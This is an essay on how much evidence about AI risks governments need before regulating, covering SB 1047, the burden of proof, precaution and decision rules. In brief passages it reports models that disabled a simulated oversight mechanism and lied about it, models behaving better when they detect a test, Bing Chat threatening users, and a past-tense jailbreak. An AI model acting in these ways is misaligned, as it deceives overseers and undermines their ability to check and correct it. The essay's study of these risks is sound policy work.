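# When evidence about AI risks is sufficient to regulate rather than keep researching

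## The choice between regulating now and researching longer

Governments have to decide how much they need to know about a danger from artificial intelligence (AI) before they make rules against it. Some harms are already happening, such as fraudsters cloning a relative's voice to ask for money. Others, such as an AI system escaping human control, have never happened, and researchers disagree about whether they could. Governments have answered differently. The European Union has passed a binding law, the AI Act, while the United States has no comparable federal statute.

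This problem is usually called the "evidence dilemma", a term from the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review that governments commissioned at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit in England. The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task. Their abilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. If policymakers act too early, they may adopt ineffective or harmful measures that prove hard to remove, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed to harm.

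The 2025 edition, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes, described the risk of early action more mildly, as measures that prove "ineffective or unnecessary". It described the risk of delay more starkly, saying that a sudden leap in capabilities could make it impossible to limit the damage. In July 2026, a United Nations scientific panel warned that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has passed, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The safety report and the panel are not fully independent sources, since the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel.

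### Two mistakes, and what "sufficient" means

A government can raise a false alarm by regulating a risk that is not real, or miss a harm by failing to regulate a risk that is. A false alarm imposes compliance costs and delays useful products or keeps them from the public entirely. A missed harm leaves whatever damage people cannot later repair. Better research makes both mistakes rarer, but with the evidence available at any given moment, a government that requires less evidence before acting will miss fewer harms and raise more false alarms.

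How strong the evidence must be therefore depends on how much harm each mistake would do. People leave a building when the fire alarm rings, even if most alarms they have heard were false, because a needless evacuation takes only a few minutes. A surgeon would need much stronger evidence before removing a kidney. Similarly, evidence that justifies requiring developers to report accidents may be far too weak to justify banning a model's release, so judging whether evidence is sufficient requires specifying the regulation it is meant to support.

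*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) sets out a procedure in which assessors must justify how much evidence they demand by how severe an error would be, who would suffer it, whether it could be reversed and what alternatives exist. The paper also opposes averaging everything into a single risk score, because strong evidence on one point can then hide a serious gap on another.

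### Keeping the status quo is also a decision

Researching longer keeps the present rules in force, and those rules distribute burdens and benefits like any others. Under them, developers largely decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to release. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most of what those frameworks contain remained voluntary. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Courts can still award damages, but it is unclear how well liability law fits harms that are hard to trace to one design choice and that involve a developer, an application builder and a user. Some steps companies take in the meantime are also permanent. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), nobody can recall the copies.

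*Regulating AI* (2026), a study of US state policy reports, found that legislators often treated AI as unavoidable and began discussing policy only after it was in wide use. When this happens, regulation follows innovation without anyone having argued that it should.

Some people argue for the status quo. The venture capitalist Martin Casado, quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), would depart from existing regulation only once the "marginal risks" of AI are understood, meaning the risks AI adds beyond what existing technology already makes possible. If a search engine gives a would-be criminal the same help as a chatbot, restricting the chatbot achieves little.

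How much risk AI adds then depends heavily on the baseline. Casado compares AI with existing computer systems, while the glossary of Bengio and colleagues compares a new model with both existing technologies and existing models. When the baseline is existing models, each release in a series could add only a little risk even if the series as a whole added a great deal. The answer also depends on whether the comparison is of persuasiveness or cost. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues summarise, with 8,221 participants, AI-written political propaganda shifted opinion by 21.2 percentage points, against 23 points for real covert propaganda, so the AI-written articles were no more persuasive. AI could still add risk by making propaganda cheaper to produce, although distributing propaganda often costs more than writing it.

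### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Decision theorists speak of risk when they know the possible outcomes and the probability of each, as in a game of dice. They speak of uncertainty when they know the outcomes but not the probabilities, and of ignorance when they do not even know the possible outcomes. In AI policy, "risk" mostly has a looser meaning. Bengio and colleagues define it as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm, whether or not anyone can quantify either.

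All three conditions occur in AI. Routine errors come closest to risk in the strict sense because testers can count them. In one study, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions, though that figure applies only to the questions and models tested.

Loss of control falls under uncertainty because researchers can describe the outcome, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, but have no record of past cases from which to estimate its frequency. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, conclude that estimating such probabilities is "not meaningful". Other experts think loss of control is likely enough to deserve attention now.

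Ignorance covers what Bengio and colleagues call "unknown unknowns". People who test AI models are familiar with it on a small scale. For example, researchers found that rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense could get it past a model's safety training. A tester who had never thought of that trick would not have tested for it.

When researchers can already estimate the probability of a harm, more data makes the estimate more precise. More data helps less when only the disaster itself would provide decisive evidence, and researchers who don't know what could go wrong can't know which data to collect. When the evidence leaves several credible possibilities open, *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* suggests asking whether the same action would be justified under each of them. If so, a government can act without first finding out which possibility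 is true.

### Who must prove what, and for which kind of rule

Arguments about whether there is "enough evidence" often confuse two questions that courts treat separately. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while civil courts in many countries require only that a claim be more likely true than not. The burden of proof determines who must supply the evidence, and therefore who loses if there is too little of it, so the burden alone can decide the outcome when little is known.

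When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he said his approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", in a passage that Casper and colleagues quote. In such debates, the burden of proof usually falls on those who want the new rule. According to *Regulating AI*, the precautionary principle would "shift the burden of proof to those promoting the technology". Most countries already do this with medicines by requiring manufacturers to show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it.

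One reason to put at least part of the burden on developers is that they know what data they trained a model on, which safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues report that much of this information stays undisclosed. The burden can also be divided. Under the scheme in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, the provider supplies evidence of what a system can and cannot do. The organisation using the system, such as a hospital, has to justify that use under its own conditions, and a designated assessor checks whether the evidence supports it.

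The kind of rule matters as much as who bears the burden of proof. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about their work. In their example of food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. For AI, banning the deployment of certain models in certain ways would be substantive, and requiring developers to register large models with the government would be process. Casper and colleagues argue that limited knowledge can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation and to adopt process regulation.

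Process rules are usually lighter than substantive ones, but they still burden providers. Duties for providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act began to apply in August 2025. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and Aguirre (2026) treat getting meaningful information from the required tests without overburdening providers as an open problem. A process rule can also become substantive. A duty to test a model and publish the result is a process rule, but if a bad result bars the model from the market, the rule is substantive and needs correspondingly better evidence to justify it.

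### How uneven the evidence is

The 2026 safety report draws on work published before December 2025 and focuses on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, where the least is known. It leaves out bias, privacy and copyright, which the previous edition covered. Even within this narrower scope, the evidence ranges from case histories like those in police files to pure theory.

Recorded incidents and surveys show that people already use AI-generated media for fraud and sexual abuse. Bengio and colleagues cite executives who authorised transfers of millions to impostors, and a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries in which 2.2% said that someone had made intimate images of them without consent. There is no reliable count of these harms, because victims of fraud are often too embarrassed to report it and incident databases collect individual cases without measuring how common they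 are.

Cyberattacks are the other clear case, and the evidence comes mostly from threat reports by AI developers and security firms. In November 2025 one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. Such reports establish that attackers use AI. The marginal risk from AI can remain in doubt even when the harm is clear, because the reports do not establish how many attacks would have happened anyway, and a rise in recorded attacks may partly reflect better detection.

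The evidence on biological weapons comes from tests and laboratory stand-ins. One model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, since that could break national security law or an international treaty, so they use harmless substitutes such as growing low-risk bacteria. "Uplift studies" try to measure marginal risk directly by comparing people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. Early studies found small effects or none, and most results were not statistically significant. A later one found that models without safeguards gave substantial help on substitute tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. Sceptics answer that a novice would still need equipment, regulated materials and practical skill. In 2025, with this dispute unresolved, several developers added safeguards to new models because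 they could not rule out that the models would help a novice.

Concern about loss of control rests on laboratory studies and on theory about how training can go wrong. In one experiment, researchers told models to pursue a goal "at all costs", and some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In an older, simpler experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot, because it had learned a goal that fit its training but wasn't the one its designers intended. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems in late 2025 lacked the abilities needed for a real loss of control, but that the relevant abilities were improving. Laboratory results are also an uncertain guide, because tests before release are poor predictors of how systems behave in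 real use.

The bodies of evidence have different gaps, so calling the first two strong and the others weak would be too simple. For fraud, investigators know that harm occurs but cannot say how much. For biological weapons, they can score a model's answers to a percentage point but have no observed harm to compare with the score. A government that considers the worst plausible outcome may rank biological weapons above fraud, reversing the order it would reach by counting only observed harm.

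Other fields have agreed ways of handling such differences. Public health reviewers use a system called GRADE to rate how certain a body of evidence is. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change ties words such as "likely" to fixed ranges of probability and records dissent where its authors cannot agree. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) found no established process for forming such a consensus and proposed that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, build one. The International AI Safety Report relies on its authors' judgement of which sources are original, influential and open about their methods.

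Even if a perfect grading system showed how likely a failure is, deciding how much failure to accept would remain a political question. Aviation has set its standard at one failure in a billion. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no major jurisdiction has set such a figure for high-risk AI, and that areas such as emergency triage have no accident record from which to derive one.

Agreeing to base policy on evidence settles little without shared rules of this kind. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) observes that two US administrations with sharply different views on regulation both made evidence the foundation of AI policy, but what counts as credible evidence remained in dispute. The paper also warns of "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control over a decision by submitting large amounts of technically complex material.

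### Five positions

People who favour waiting want stronger evidence that a harm is real, and that AI adds to it, before governments impose binding limits. People who favour precaution would act against a serious or irreversible threat without full proof. Others weigh expected costs and benefits, and would adopt a rule if they expect it to prevent more harm than it causes. Some would begin with rules that produce evidence by requiring developers to test, document and report. Others would pass a provisional law now, which would expire, face review by a set date, or change when specified evidence appears.

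## The case for waiting until the evidence is stronger

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that covered AI models costing more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to adopt safety protocols against catastrophic harm and allowed the state attorney general to sue those whose models caused it. Wiener narrowed the bill that summer so that the attorney general could sue only after a harm or when one was imminent, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it anyway on 29 September.

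In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that California's AI bill judged models by their size. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security", while large models would face strict standards even for basic tasks. He wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, and Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that he was working with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others to develop one. But Newsom also wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he had just signed more than a dozen bills on known AI risks. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, found it hard to reconcile Newsom's call for safety protocols with his veto of a bill that mainly required developers to have them. Newsom's objection about small models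 also supports widening the bill's scope rather than delaying regulation.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, made a more scientific argument in a letter to Wiener, calling the science of AI safety "still in its infancy" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). The bill attached liability to "critical harm", but developers had no standardised test to determine with confidence whether a model might cause it. She also saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would lead to mass casualties, and ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation, which she thought the bill largely ignored. Lofgren and seven other California members later wrote to Newsom about the bill (House Science Committee Democrats). Her two objections need different remedies, since better evidence of danger would not give developers a reliable test.

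Five days before the veto, seventeen academics, including Bommasani and Arora, argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard". Otherwise, they warned, major legislation could do more harm than good. They did not define "highly committal", and people disagreed about whether SB 1047 qualified. Lofgren expected its liability provisions to stop companies from releasing open models. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" and pointed out that it had no licensing regime.

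prof serious (2026), a chartered engineer who supports safety regulation in general, makes a more recent version of this argument in *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*. The paper objects to commitments based on "conjecture" about what a technology might do, and calls for governments to prepare to react quickly to evidence of harm.

The case for waiting depends on four premises. The first is that early rules are hard to undo, since otherwise a government could try one and repeal it. The second is that people will soon learn something from research and use, and the third is that harms will appear early enough for that knowledge to be useful. The fourth is that existing law will protect people reasonably well in the meantime.

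### Early rules are hard to undo

prof serious argues that rules made while a technology is immature can shape its basic design, and that those effects may outlast the rules. A legislature can repeal a statute more easily than engineers can rebuild what they designed to comply with it. Restrictions can also stop the experiments that would show whether they are needed, which prolongs the uncertainty used to justify them. Some of the losses are invisible, because nobody can count the applications that developers never built.

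Lofgren argued, for example, that if developers were liable for what strangers did with their models, they would stop publishing them, and small companies that rely on free models would lose access. If developers had to be able to shut a model down at any time, she said, no entrepreneur would want to build a product on it. She also cited Meta's decision not to release some advanced models in Europe because of the rules there. That decision shows that companies do withhold products in response to regulation, but the European rules may still have been justified.

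Later events support the premise in one respect. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* noted that by June 2025 developers were improving models by giving them more computing power while they answered, as well as during training. Building a model of a given ability also took less computing power than before. A threshold based on training cost and written into law in 2024 could soon have missed models as capable as those it was meant to cover. The report recommends that policymakers plan from the start to update such thresholds and, if necessary, to replace the measure they use.

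The best objection to waiting is that technology becomes hard to change too. While a government waits, companies and their customers build on whatever design came first. The California report cites the early internet, whose designers built it for a small, trusted community and left security flaws that were very hard to remove later.

The premise therefore counts most against rules that dictate how developers must build a model, and less against duties to report or register, which have few lasting effects after repeal. Casper and colleagues argue that the main harm from a badly set registration threshold is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork.

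### Research and use will soon teach more

People who expected to learn more by waiting were right. New evidence emerged in the nine months between the veto and the California report, and it strengthened the case for rules. In February 2025 OpenAI rated the risk from its technology as "medium" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous operation. In April it said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early-warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* concluded that evidence of risks from weapons and loss of control had grown.

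More evidence did not bring agreement, however. According to the same report, some experts thought the less established risks were decades away, while others thought society-wide harm could come within months. New evidence also suggested that models can often distinguish tests from real use. If they behave better in tests, further testing could be falsely reassuring.

Waiting also has no natural end unless someone says what evidence would be enough. In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues proposed four milestones: a classification of risks, research on the marginal risk of each, a classification of possible policies, and a blueprint matching policies to conditions. Casper and colleagues call these "unworkably vague" and point out that a public database of AI risks that predated the proposal could already count as the first. The blueprint could answer this objection by committing policymakers in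 advance to the evidence they would act on, but Bommasani and colleagues left its contents to later work. The newsletter Transformer argued that anyone truly committed to evidence-based regulation should supply concrete triggers for action.

### Harms will appear in time to correct them

Past warnings about AI have sometimes been wrong. Casado (2024) recalls in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* that many people thought OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. Companies have since run far more powerful models for years with, in his words, "minimal effects on the threat landscape". He also found no meaningful example of deepfakes skewing the 2024 US presidential election, despite widespread predictions that they would.

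There is a more general reason to expect gradual effects. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without resembling a superintelligent being. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit the transformation more than AI's capabilities will. If AI spreads only as fast as hospitals and companies can reorganise around it, regulators have a better chance of noticing problems while they are small.

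Attackers don't have to reorganise a hospital, though. A criminal can use a new model the day it comes out, without a procurement process or a regulator's approval. Casado's examples are also from 2024 or earlier, and within a year of his article, a developer reported an intrusion in which AI had done most of the work. The false alarms he cites are a good reason to distrust confident predictions, but they are weak evidence about models with abilities that GPT-2 lacked.

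The case for waiting is weakest for catastrophes. Transformer observed that ideally nobody will ever have evidence of an AI catastrophe, because none will happen. It added that if legislators start work only after a dangerous capability appears, a law might take another 24 months. A good safety record can also mislead. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings before the tenth ended in disaster.

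Waiting is therefore easier to defend for a chatbot's wrong answers than for an engineered epidemic. Wrong answers are frequent and usually do limited damage, so a regulator can learn from the first thousand, but even one epidemic may do unacceptable harm.

### Existing law covers much of the gap

Companies that develop AI already have to obey the law. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, where Casado is a partner, holds that criminal, civil rights, consumer protection and antitrust law should still apply when people use AI to break the law. Its *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used* says agencies should have the resources to enforce those laws, and that new laws should address clearly defined marginal risks. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) similarly identified the bill's regulation of model development as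 its fundamental problem.

Relying on existing law works well for fraud with a cloned voice, because deceiving someone out of their money is illegal whatever tool the fraudster uses, and there is a person to prosecute. It works less well for loss of control, since there may be no criminal user and fraud law does not require developers to test a model before release.

Existing law also tends to act after the damage is done. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* found that when legislators leave a gap, oversight falls largely to the courts, which apply older law to one dispute at a time. Regulators with broad powers can help, but only within their jurisdiction. In his response to the veto, published by the California State Senate, Wiener said that developers had promised to manage the risks but that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable".

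Some opponents of SB 1047 expected Congress to pass a law covering the same risks. In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren said that AI was an issue for the federal government and that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance". More than two years later, Congress has still not passed such a law, a longer wait than this argument suggested.

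### What to build in the meantime

Most of these writers want governments to prepare while they wait. Bommasani and colleagues proposed an early-warning system in which testers would try to draw dangerous behaviour out of models before release. After release, people would report misuse and its consequences under a protocol specifying who should receive the warnings.

prof serious would create an observatory with access to data about how people use AI, reports of accidents and near misses, and a channel for people whom AI has affected. It would have a direct route to bodies that could order changes to a system or restrict a particular use. Near misses are especially valuable because they allow officials to act before anyone is hurt.

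An observatory like this would probably need its own law, because companies have little reason to volunteer embarrassing data and officials cannot restrict a product without legal authority. A government that followed the proposal would postpone limits on AI, but it would have to pass a law early that lets it detect problems and respond to them.

The other preparation is resilience, which means strengthening society so that an attack or accident does less damage, whatever its cause. Repairing a flaw in a hospital's software protects the hospital from attackers whether or not they use AI. Suppliers of biological materials who check their buyers make it harder to build a weapon, with or without a chatbot's help. This is the most persuasive part of the case for waiting, because such measures are worthwhile even if AI's marginal risk turns out to be small, so governments can adopt them without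 settling that dispute.

Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they would not rely only on making models behave well or keeping them from people who would misuse them. Bommasani and Narayanan also signed the 2024 article, but the newer essay goes beyond a call to wait. Casado would keep existing rules for now, while Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and want serious reform of institutions.

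In medicine, for example, clinical trials will hold back the benefits if AI speeds up drug discovery, so they ask how to make drug testing faster and more efficient. They also criticise resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. Such reforms could mean loosening some existing rules, so their programme does not defend the status quo. They accept that slowing change can provide "valuable time", but they object to treating slower AI progress as the main way to keep society safe.

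They also want early warning of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research itself. Most tests of this use tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI has improved rapidly on those. Kapoor and colleagues instead gave AI agents open-ended research to do, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The team plans to repeat the tests regularly with better models.

AI may spread faster than society can build resilience to it. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that the adoption of AI in US critical infrastructure is outpacing the ability to safeguard against its risks. This casts doubt on the expectation that slow adoption will leave time to adapt. Building resilience also requires work from many hospitals, banks and utilities, whereas a rule like SB 1047 would have bound a handful of developers. Unless someone pays for those defences, a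 government that postpones regulation in favour of resilience may end up without either.

### Whether the available evidence is biased

Anyone who waits for stronger evidence depends on what researchers and companies produce. Casper and colleagues argue that this evidence systematically underrepresents certain problems, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes became aggressive and threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes, so outside researchers lost a chance to learn from the case. Companies also have a legal reason to keep quiet, since an engineer's written warning can help someone who later sues.

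Other harms go unnoticed because they are difficult to measure. Developers can train a language model to stop making openly hostile statements about a group and easily check that it has stopped, but the model may still associate that group with worse things in subtler ways. Standard tests don't always help. Casper and colleagues cite a review that found many tests of harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general capability. Harms without precedent are even harder to study.

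These gaps affect how much a government can learn when researchers look for a harm and find nothing. Suppose the government initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the harm exists. If the researchers' methods would detect a real harm nine times out of ten, finding nothing lowers that probability to about 9%. If the methods would detect it only one time in ten, the probability falls only to about 47%.

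Biased evidence can also overstate the risks. Much of the newer evidence about weapons came from developers' own reports, and one professor suspects that exaggerated fears may help established companies by making it harder for newcomers to attract investment. Bias is a reason to trust reassuring findings less, but it doesn't show that the hidden risks are large.

Financial interests make it harder to decide whom to trust. At a public event reported by Fortune (2024), Casado said, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias," and added that he had nevertheless been "driving the conversation" about SB 1047. He hoped academics and technologists would inform policymakers in future.

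Casper and colleagues doubt that academics are independent enough of industry. They cite research showing that a large majority of the computer science faculty studied had worked for large technology companies or received funding from them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the twenty organisations with the most papers accepted at the NeurIPS conference in 2023.

They also charge that the 2024 article asking for a high evidentiary standard did not disclose the industry affiliations of five of its seventeen authors: Fei-Fei Li, Joelle Pineau, Gaël Varoquaux, Ion Stoica and Percy Liang. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies that AI regulation might affect. In October 2024 the authors added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but it did not name the companies.

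The omission was a failing, because policymakers might have read the article differently had they known, but it does not refute the argument. The article also supported transparency requirements and suggested a registry of capable models, which would be odd proposals from people trying only to protect AI companies.

All seventeen authors published a journal article on the same subject in July 2025, with three people who had worked on the California report. This time they disclosed many of their ties, including Li's position at World Labs, Stoica's at Databricks and Anyscale, and Liang's at Together AI. They listed no ties for Pineau or Varoquaux, whose positions may have changed by then.

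The new article also conceded part of the criticism, acknowledging that evidence-based policy "has at times been co-opted to justify inaction". It gave the tobacco industry as an example and cited Casper and colleagues' paper in the same passage. It recommended requiring major AI companies to tell governments and the public more about their safety practices. The two groups now largely agree on disclosure but remain further apart on binding limits. The 2024 article would require strong evidence before imposing them, while Casper and colleagues do not think weak evidence is always a decisive reason for delay.

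## The case for precaution when harm could be irreversible

International environmental law has long treated incomplete evidence as a poor reason for delay. Under Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" to justify postponing cost-effective measures against them.

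Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration is the best-known version of the precautionary principle. Other versions require much more, so two people who both support precaution can disagree about almost every rule.

### Weak and strong forms

Principle 15 is a weak form of precaution. It rules out a lack of full certainty as an excuse for delay, but it doesn't oblige governments to act. They can still postpone a rule because it costs too much or the threat is minor. Few people object to Principle 15, since regulators are never fully certain of anything. Even the seventeen academics who wanted a high evidentiary standard for AI laws could accept it, because a high standard need not require certainty.

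The strong form of the precautionary principle places the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. A group of scientists, lawyers and environmental activists adopted a statement of it in 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The European Union's 2006 chemicals regulation, REACH, works similarly under the heading "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register safety information before selling it. The weak form allows a government to restrict a product when nobody knows whether it is dangerous, while the strong form keeps such a product off the market until its maker supplies the evidence.

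In *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), the philosopher Neil Manson found the same three parts in every version of the principle: a threat, the evidence needed to act on it, and the response. In the Rio Declaration, the threat is serious or irreversible environmental damage, the evidence must point to that threat but need not be certain, and the response is a cost-effective measure. The Wingspread statement does not require the damage to be serious, so it covers far more activities.

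A precautionary rule for AI also needs to specify a threat, the evidence required and a response. For example, the threat might be a model that helps novices make a biological weapon, the evidence an uplift study in which novices did much better with the model, and the response a duty to add safeguards before release. If the rule covered any conceivable harm, accepted a theoretical argument as evidence and imposed a ban, it would prohibit nearly everything. The developers who added biological safeguards in 2025 as a precaution applied something like the strong form of precaution to themselves.

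Nearly every harm is irreversible in some sense, and governments accept many activities that cause some deaths. The case for precaution is strongest when a harm is both very grave and beyond repair, such as human extinction or a lasting loss of control over AI systems. Publishing a model's weights is also permanent, but how much that matters depends on what the model can do.

### Choosing by the worst outcome

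Two decision rules that don't require probabilities are often used to defend precaution. Under maximin, a government chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, it chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how much worse an option would turn out than the best option available in the same circumstances.

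Suppose a government can either regulate AI or wait, and AI will turn out to be either benign or harmful. The losses below are invented and could stand for money, lives or both.

| | Loss if AI is benign | Loss if AI is harmful | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate | 10 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Wait | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 970 |

Regulation causes a loss of 10 even if AI is benign, because companies have to comply and some useful products arrive late. If AI is harmful, the rules prevent most of the damage, reducing the loss from 1,000 to 30. Maximin therefore favours regulating, because it compares the worst outcome of each choice. Minimax regret also favours regulating, because a government that regulated benign AI would lose 10 more than necessary, while one that waited and met harmful AI would lose 970 more than necessary.

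Neither calculation depends on how likely harmful AI is. Weighing each loss by its probability could favour waiting if harm were unlikely enough, but maximin gives the same answer whether the chance is one in ten or one in a billion. That makes maximin useful when nobody can estimate the chance, but it also lets anyone who can imagine a terrible enough outcome determine the result.

### When regulation could cause a catastrophe

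Opponents of AI rules can imagine terrible outcomes too. Suppose regulation slows careful developers so much that a less careful rival, perhaps in another country, takes the lead and causes a disaster. Regulating then leads to a loss of 1,000. Waiting keeps the careful developers ahead, but competition still does some damage, and the loss is 200.

| | AI is benign | AI is harmful | Rules would hand the lead to a careless rival | Worst loss | Largest regret |
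|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate | 10 | 30 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Wait | 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 970 |

Maximin now gives a tie, because either choice could lead to a loss of 1,000. Minimax regret still favours regulating, because the largest regret from regulating is 800, compared with 970 from waiting. But these results are fragile. If the rival's disaster caused a loss of 1,001 instead of 1,000, maximin would favour waiting.

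Minimax regret has a stranger weakness, in that adding an option nobody would choose can change the ranking of the others. Suppose an official proposes subsidising the country's own developers to race ahead, with losses of 0 if AI is benign, 2,000 if it is harmful and 0 against the careless rival. This option is terrible by either rule, but its loss of 0 against the rival raises the regret from regulating in that case from 800 to 1,000. The largest regret from waiting is still 970, so waiting now beats regulating, although neither policy has changed.

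In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) and *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein largely accepts the weak form of the principle but argues that the strong form is paralysing because every option carries risks. A country that rejects nuclear power as unsafe may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. A regulator that demands more testing of a new drug protects patients from side effects, but other patients may die while they wait for it. A rule against doing anything that could cause serious harm would therefore forbid a government to regulate, to refuse to regulate, or to choose anything in between.

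Sunstein thinks precaution seems to give clear advice only because people overlook some risks. They pay more attention to dangers that are vivid or recent, and they mind a new loss more than a missed benefit. Someone who has just read about an AI system escaping its developer's control will think mostly about the case where AI is harmful, while an official who works on competition with China every day may think mostly about the risk from a careless rival.

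The added column, in which the rival causes the disaster, is realistic only if the rules would slow careful developers considerably, the rival is close enough to overtake them, and it is careless enough to cause a catastrophe that they would have avoided. Each of these conditions needs evidence, just as each step towards a loss of control does. Sunstein's objection is a strong reason to examine the risks of regulating, but it doesn't show that they are as large as the risks of waiting.

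### Deciding which catastrophes count

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate change, accepts that maximin is a bad rule for everyday life, because anyone who always followed it would refuse to cross a road to collect a prize. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he adapts conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls to identify the unusual cases in which maximin is reasonable. Decision makers must lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin secures, and reject only options with possible outcomes they could not accept. Gardiner adds that they should consider only realistic outcomes, which excludes disasters that someone has merely imagined.

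The two-column table fits these conditions well. Regulating limits the loss to 30, and avoiding that loss matters little when the alternative could lead to a loss of 1,000. With the careless rival included, regulating no longer keeps the worst outcome acceptable, so a government can't use Gardiner's argument unless it judges a disaster caused by the rival unrealistic or finds a better option.

Gardiner's condition about gains is especially hard to satisfy for AI. If AI could help find cures for major diseases, a rule that delayed it by ten years might lead to many deaths, and few people would call that a small sacrifice. Delaying a new model by several weeks would sacrifice much less. His conditions therefore support brief or limited measures more readily than a long ban.

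The philosopher Daniel Steel offers another way out of the paralysis in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He requires consistency: the principle used to justify a precaution must not also rule it out. If a government restricts AI because there is a plausible way AI could cause a catastrophe, it must also ask whether there is a plausible way the restriction could cause one. If so, it must choose a different precaution or change its standard of evidence for both dangers. Among the precautions that pass this test, Steel would choose those with smaller drawbacks.

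Suppose the government could persuade the rival country to adopt the same rules. The loss might be 40 if AI is benign, because negotiation and inspection are expensive, 60 if it is harmful and 250 against the careless rival. The worst loss falls to 250 and the largest regret to 50, so the joint rules are better than regulating alone or waiting under both maximin and minimax regret. These figures assume that the rival signs and largely complies, which would be the difficult part. But they show why a government that faces a possible catastrophe whether it regulates alone or waits should look for more options before giving up on precaution.

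Sceptics also have to be consistent. A government that demands experimental proof of loss of control before it regulates cannot reject regulation because of an untested claim about a rival. If it accepts theoretical arguments against regulation, it has to accept them for regulation too.

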